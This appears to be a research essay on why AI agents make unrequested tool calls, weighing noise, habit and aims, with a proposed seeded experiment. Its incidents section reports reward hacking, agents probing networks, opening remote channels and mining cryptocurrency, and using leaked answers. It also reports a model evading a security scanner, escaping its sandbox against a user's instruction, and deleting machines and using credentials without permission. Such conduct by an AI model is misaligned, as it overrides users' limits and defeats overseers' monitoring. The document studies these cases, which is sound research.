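Training on random rewards is a harsher test because the reward opposes no behavior. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews a surprising result in which random rewards raised a Qwen mathematics model's score on a standard benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse. The reason is still unclear. Clipping may have strengthened the Qwen model's existing habit of reasoning in code, the model may have already seen much of the benchmark, or stronger models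 may suffer less from random rewards.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studies how the effect depends on the starting model. The researchers took several publicly released versions of OLMo-2, an open language model, saved at different points in its training. They trained these versions further on arithmetic problems, giving each response a random reward.

An early version, which had seen 34 billion tokens of text, gained 0.5 points on average. A version from the end of the main training phase, at about 3.9 trillion tokens, gained 4.3. The next version had also seen 5 billion tokens of more selectively chosen text, and it gained 26.8 points on average from a start of 13.5%. Four of its eight runs finished between 59.0% and 77.5%, so the other four must have averaged between 8% and 17%, close to where they began. The eight runs had the same starting model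 and the same kind of reward, and differed only by chance.

The outcome depended on the starting model as well as on chance. In another experiment, Mao and colleagues trained the last two of these versions on identical responses with identical random rewards, 16 times for each set of responses. The later version reached up to 80.0%, while the earlier one never finished above 14.0%.

Training on random tokens instead of arithmetic questions still raised accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% when the prompt kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. Without the instruction, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%.

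These experiments measured accuracy, not tool calls, and the gains were not stable. Across twelve later versions of OLMo-2, the average change ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points. But the experiments show that noise and habit are compatible explanations. Earlier training determines which behaviours are available to spread, and noise can then determine whether they do.

### Incidents

Several companies have reported tool calls that nobody asked for. Some of these calls had no bearing on the score, some earned a reward the developers did not intend, and some were a shortcut to the scored answer. None of the models was a forecaster trained on a Brier score, so these cases are only indirect evidence about predictors.

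Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe the mildest case in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. It appeared with OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. The researchers call this reward hacking, meaning that the model exploited a flaw in how training measured success, but they don't identify the flaw. A loss on final answers alone would give the model no reason to do sums in a browser, so a separate reward for using the browser is a plausible cause.

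The behaviour became more common in later models. Williams and colleagues counted 11.0 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.2 and 35.2 from GPT-5.4. They had predicted only 1.7 for GPT-5.4 after having it continue old conversations. So even a developer that knows about an unwanted tool call and tests for it may badly underestimate how often it will occur.

ROME, a coding agent from Alibaba, is the most worrying case. According to *Let It Flow* (2025), the cloud firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers. The team first suspected a misconfiguration or an outside attacker, but then matched the alerts to times when the agent was running code during reinforcement learning. Some tool calls probed the internal network, one opened a channel that let an outside computer reach the servers, and others used the training hardware to mine cryptocurrency. The agent was not asked to do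 any of this and did not need to do it to complete its tasks.

The training curves showed no sign of the problem. This is expected if the calls did not affect the loss, since the curves show only what the reward measures. The alerts recurred intermittently over several runs with no clear pattern in time, whereas a behaviour that the reward reinforced would normally become more frequent.

Shortcuts to the answer are easier to explain, because a score that depends only on the final answer rewards them. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports examples from BrowseComp, a test of hard questions that models answer by searching the web. In a run with several agents working together, an improved check flagged 11 "unintended solutions", slightly under 1% of the questions. Anthropic blocked the leaks and ran those questions again, and the model still got 8 right. The same check on Claude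 Sonnet 4.6 also flagged 11, and Anthropic reports that this model got 5 right on the second attempt. These results come from tests rather than training, but the tests also scored only the final answer.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for long periods, which the company was using internally. In one case, while trying to solve a problem, the model noticed that other systems had submitted successful solutions privately. It tried to obtain them, and when a security scanner blocked the attempt, it worked around the scanner.

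In another case, the user had told the model to post results only to an internal chat, but the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on called for a public submission. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its isolated environment and published the results. OpenAI paused access and added a monitor that reviews whole transcripts. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier tasks with the new safeguards, the incidents that got past them were minor. In one, without a good reason, the model explored other running machines and tried to enter some that belonged to other employees.

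The news site Forkast reports similar cases from OpenAI's system card for a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol. That model deleted material on three virtual machines its user had not named and used stored credentials without the user's permission.

| Case | How often | Group | Did only the final answer count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 using a browser for arithmetic | 1 reply in about 2,800 | Rewarded by mistake | Probably not |
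| ROME opening a remote channel and mining | Intermittently, in several runs | Ignored by the score | Training aimed at completing tasks, which is similar |
| Claude models finding leaked answers | 11 questions for each model | Shortcut | Yes, but in a test |
| OpenAI's long-running model seeking private solutions | One described case | Shortcut | Unclear; the model was in internal use |
| The same model exploring other machines | One described case | Probably ignored | Unclear |
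| GPT-5.6 Sol using stored credentials | One described case | Probably a shortcut to finishing the task | Unclear |

Lu and Bengio describe agents that left notes for each other. This was probably one of the shortcuts, since the notes presumably helped the agents find the answers.

Only the first three rows indicate frequency, and only the calculator row gives a rate. Companies also choose which incidents to describe, so the mix in the table may not be typical.

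### Evidence of aims

A persistent aim would show up as calls that serve the same end across unrelated tasks, continue in a different form when something blocks them, and don't improve the score. None of these cases clearly has all three features.

ROME's mining was unrelated to its task and did not improve the score, yet it recurred. But the published account doesn't show the agent protecting the mining operation, using the proceeds, or finding another way to mine after the firewall intervened. OpenAI's long-running model did persist when blocked, but it was trying to finish its assigned task. Neither case clearly shows an agent determined to do something unrelated to its task.

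Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, takes the second case very seriously, describing it as an early form of instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with different goals to seek the same useful things, such as access and resources. He doubts that monitoring will be enough as models get better at evading it. His description seems fair, and it doesn't require the model to have a hidden aim, because the assigned task gives it a motive. For a predictor, his warning applies more to calls that improve the forecast, such as fetching the key to an encrypted file, than to calls that don't affect it.

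ROME is harder to reconcile with LawZero's argument that coordinated harm is rare unless training selects for it. Opening a remote channel and setting up mining software each take several correct steps, and apparently nothing rewarded either action.

One reply is that rare events still happen in large training runs. If an agent did something like this once in 100,000 runs, a million runs would contain about ten cases. The other reply is that instructions for both steps are common online, and a model that has learned them as a single script can produce the whole script after one unlucky choice. *The Missing Half* (2026) sorts risky behaviour during training into five levels, according to how much the model's instructions suggest it. The highest level is for behaviour that nothing in the current training suggests and that comes only from knowledge from pretraining. ROME's mining seems to belong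 there.

The second reply preserves the argument for networks that start from random weights but weakens it for pretrained models, and the OLMo experiments support this. Random rewards don't select for any of the many coordinated steps needed to solve an arithmetic problem. The earliest version gained almost nothing from training with them, as LawZero's argument would predict, but a much later version sometimes went from 13.5% to over 70%. Although the experiments tested arithmetic that the prompts asked for, not sabotage, they show that a complex behaviour can become common in a pretrained model without any signal that selects it.

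On this evidence, habit is the best general explanation for the tool calls that the loss leaves unconstrained, with chance deciding which habits spread. There is little sign so far of a stable hidden aim behind these calls. That is only limited reassurance, because a pretrained model's habits can include mining cryptocurrency on other people's computers.

### An experiment

Researchers could test this directly by training a predictor on final answers, giving it a harmless, easily recognised tool call that cannot affect the loss, and tracking how often it makes that call.

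The questions should have outcomes that are already fixed, and the sources should be saved copies. The predictor could choose between a database and an exact mirror, and it could also have a tool that always returns the word "done". These calls should not use up its limited turns, or the loss would discourage them. The researchers could check that a call is neutral by forcing it in some runs, blocking it in others, and confirming that the average Brier score is the same.

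They would then train the same starting model many times, changing only the random seed, and sample perhaps 1,000 transcripts from each copy at regular intervals. If a copy makes the call in 1% of transcripts, a sample of that size measures the rate to within about 0.3 percentage points.

| Explanation | What happens across seeds | What happens if the tools swap names |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Use rises in some copies and falls in others | The spread stays about the same |
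| Habit | Use stays near its starting rate, or the commoner call wins in most copies | The preference follows the name |
| Aim | Use rises in most copies, even from a low start | The preference follows what the tool does |

Sixteen copies would be enough to detect a strong trend. If use were equally likely to rise or fall, it would rise in 13 or more of the 16 only about 1% of the time. Training 16 copies of a small model is feasible, since Mao and colleagues trained 32 copies of a 7-billion-parameter model in each condition of their random-token experiment.

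If a tool call became more frequent in most copies, that alone would not show that the model has an aim. Clipping, length weighting and whole-transcript credit can also produce trends, so the researchers should repeat the experiment with each one switched off. They should also repeat it from several starting models, because a preferred call that changes with the starting model is probably a habit.

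Mao and colleagues came closest to this test by comparing many seeds under a reward that carries no information, but they did not track any neutral call. The integer experiment tracked neutral choices, but they were single numbers rather than tool calls.

A tool that only returns "done" can reveal calls made through noise or habit, but calling it would serve no plausible aim. To look for aims, the researchers could add a decoy call that appears to grant something useful for many purposes, such as wider access or more computing time, but grants nothing. The decoy would have to look ordinary, because a model may recognise a test. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether transcripts came from tests, it correctly identified at least 98.9% of those from each type of conventional test and mistook only 5.4% of real conversations for tests. If a predictor could recognise a decoy this easily,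 its ignoring the decoy would be little evidence of what it would do with a real call.
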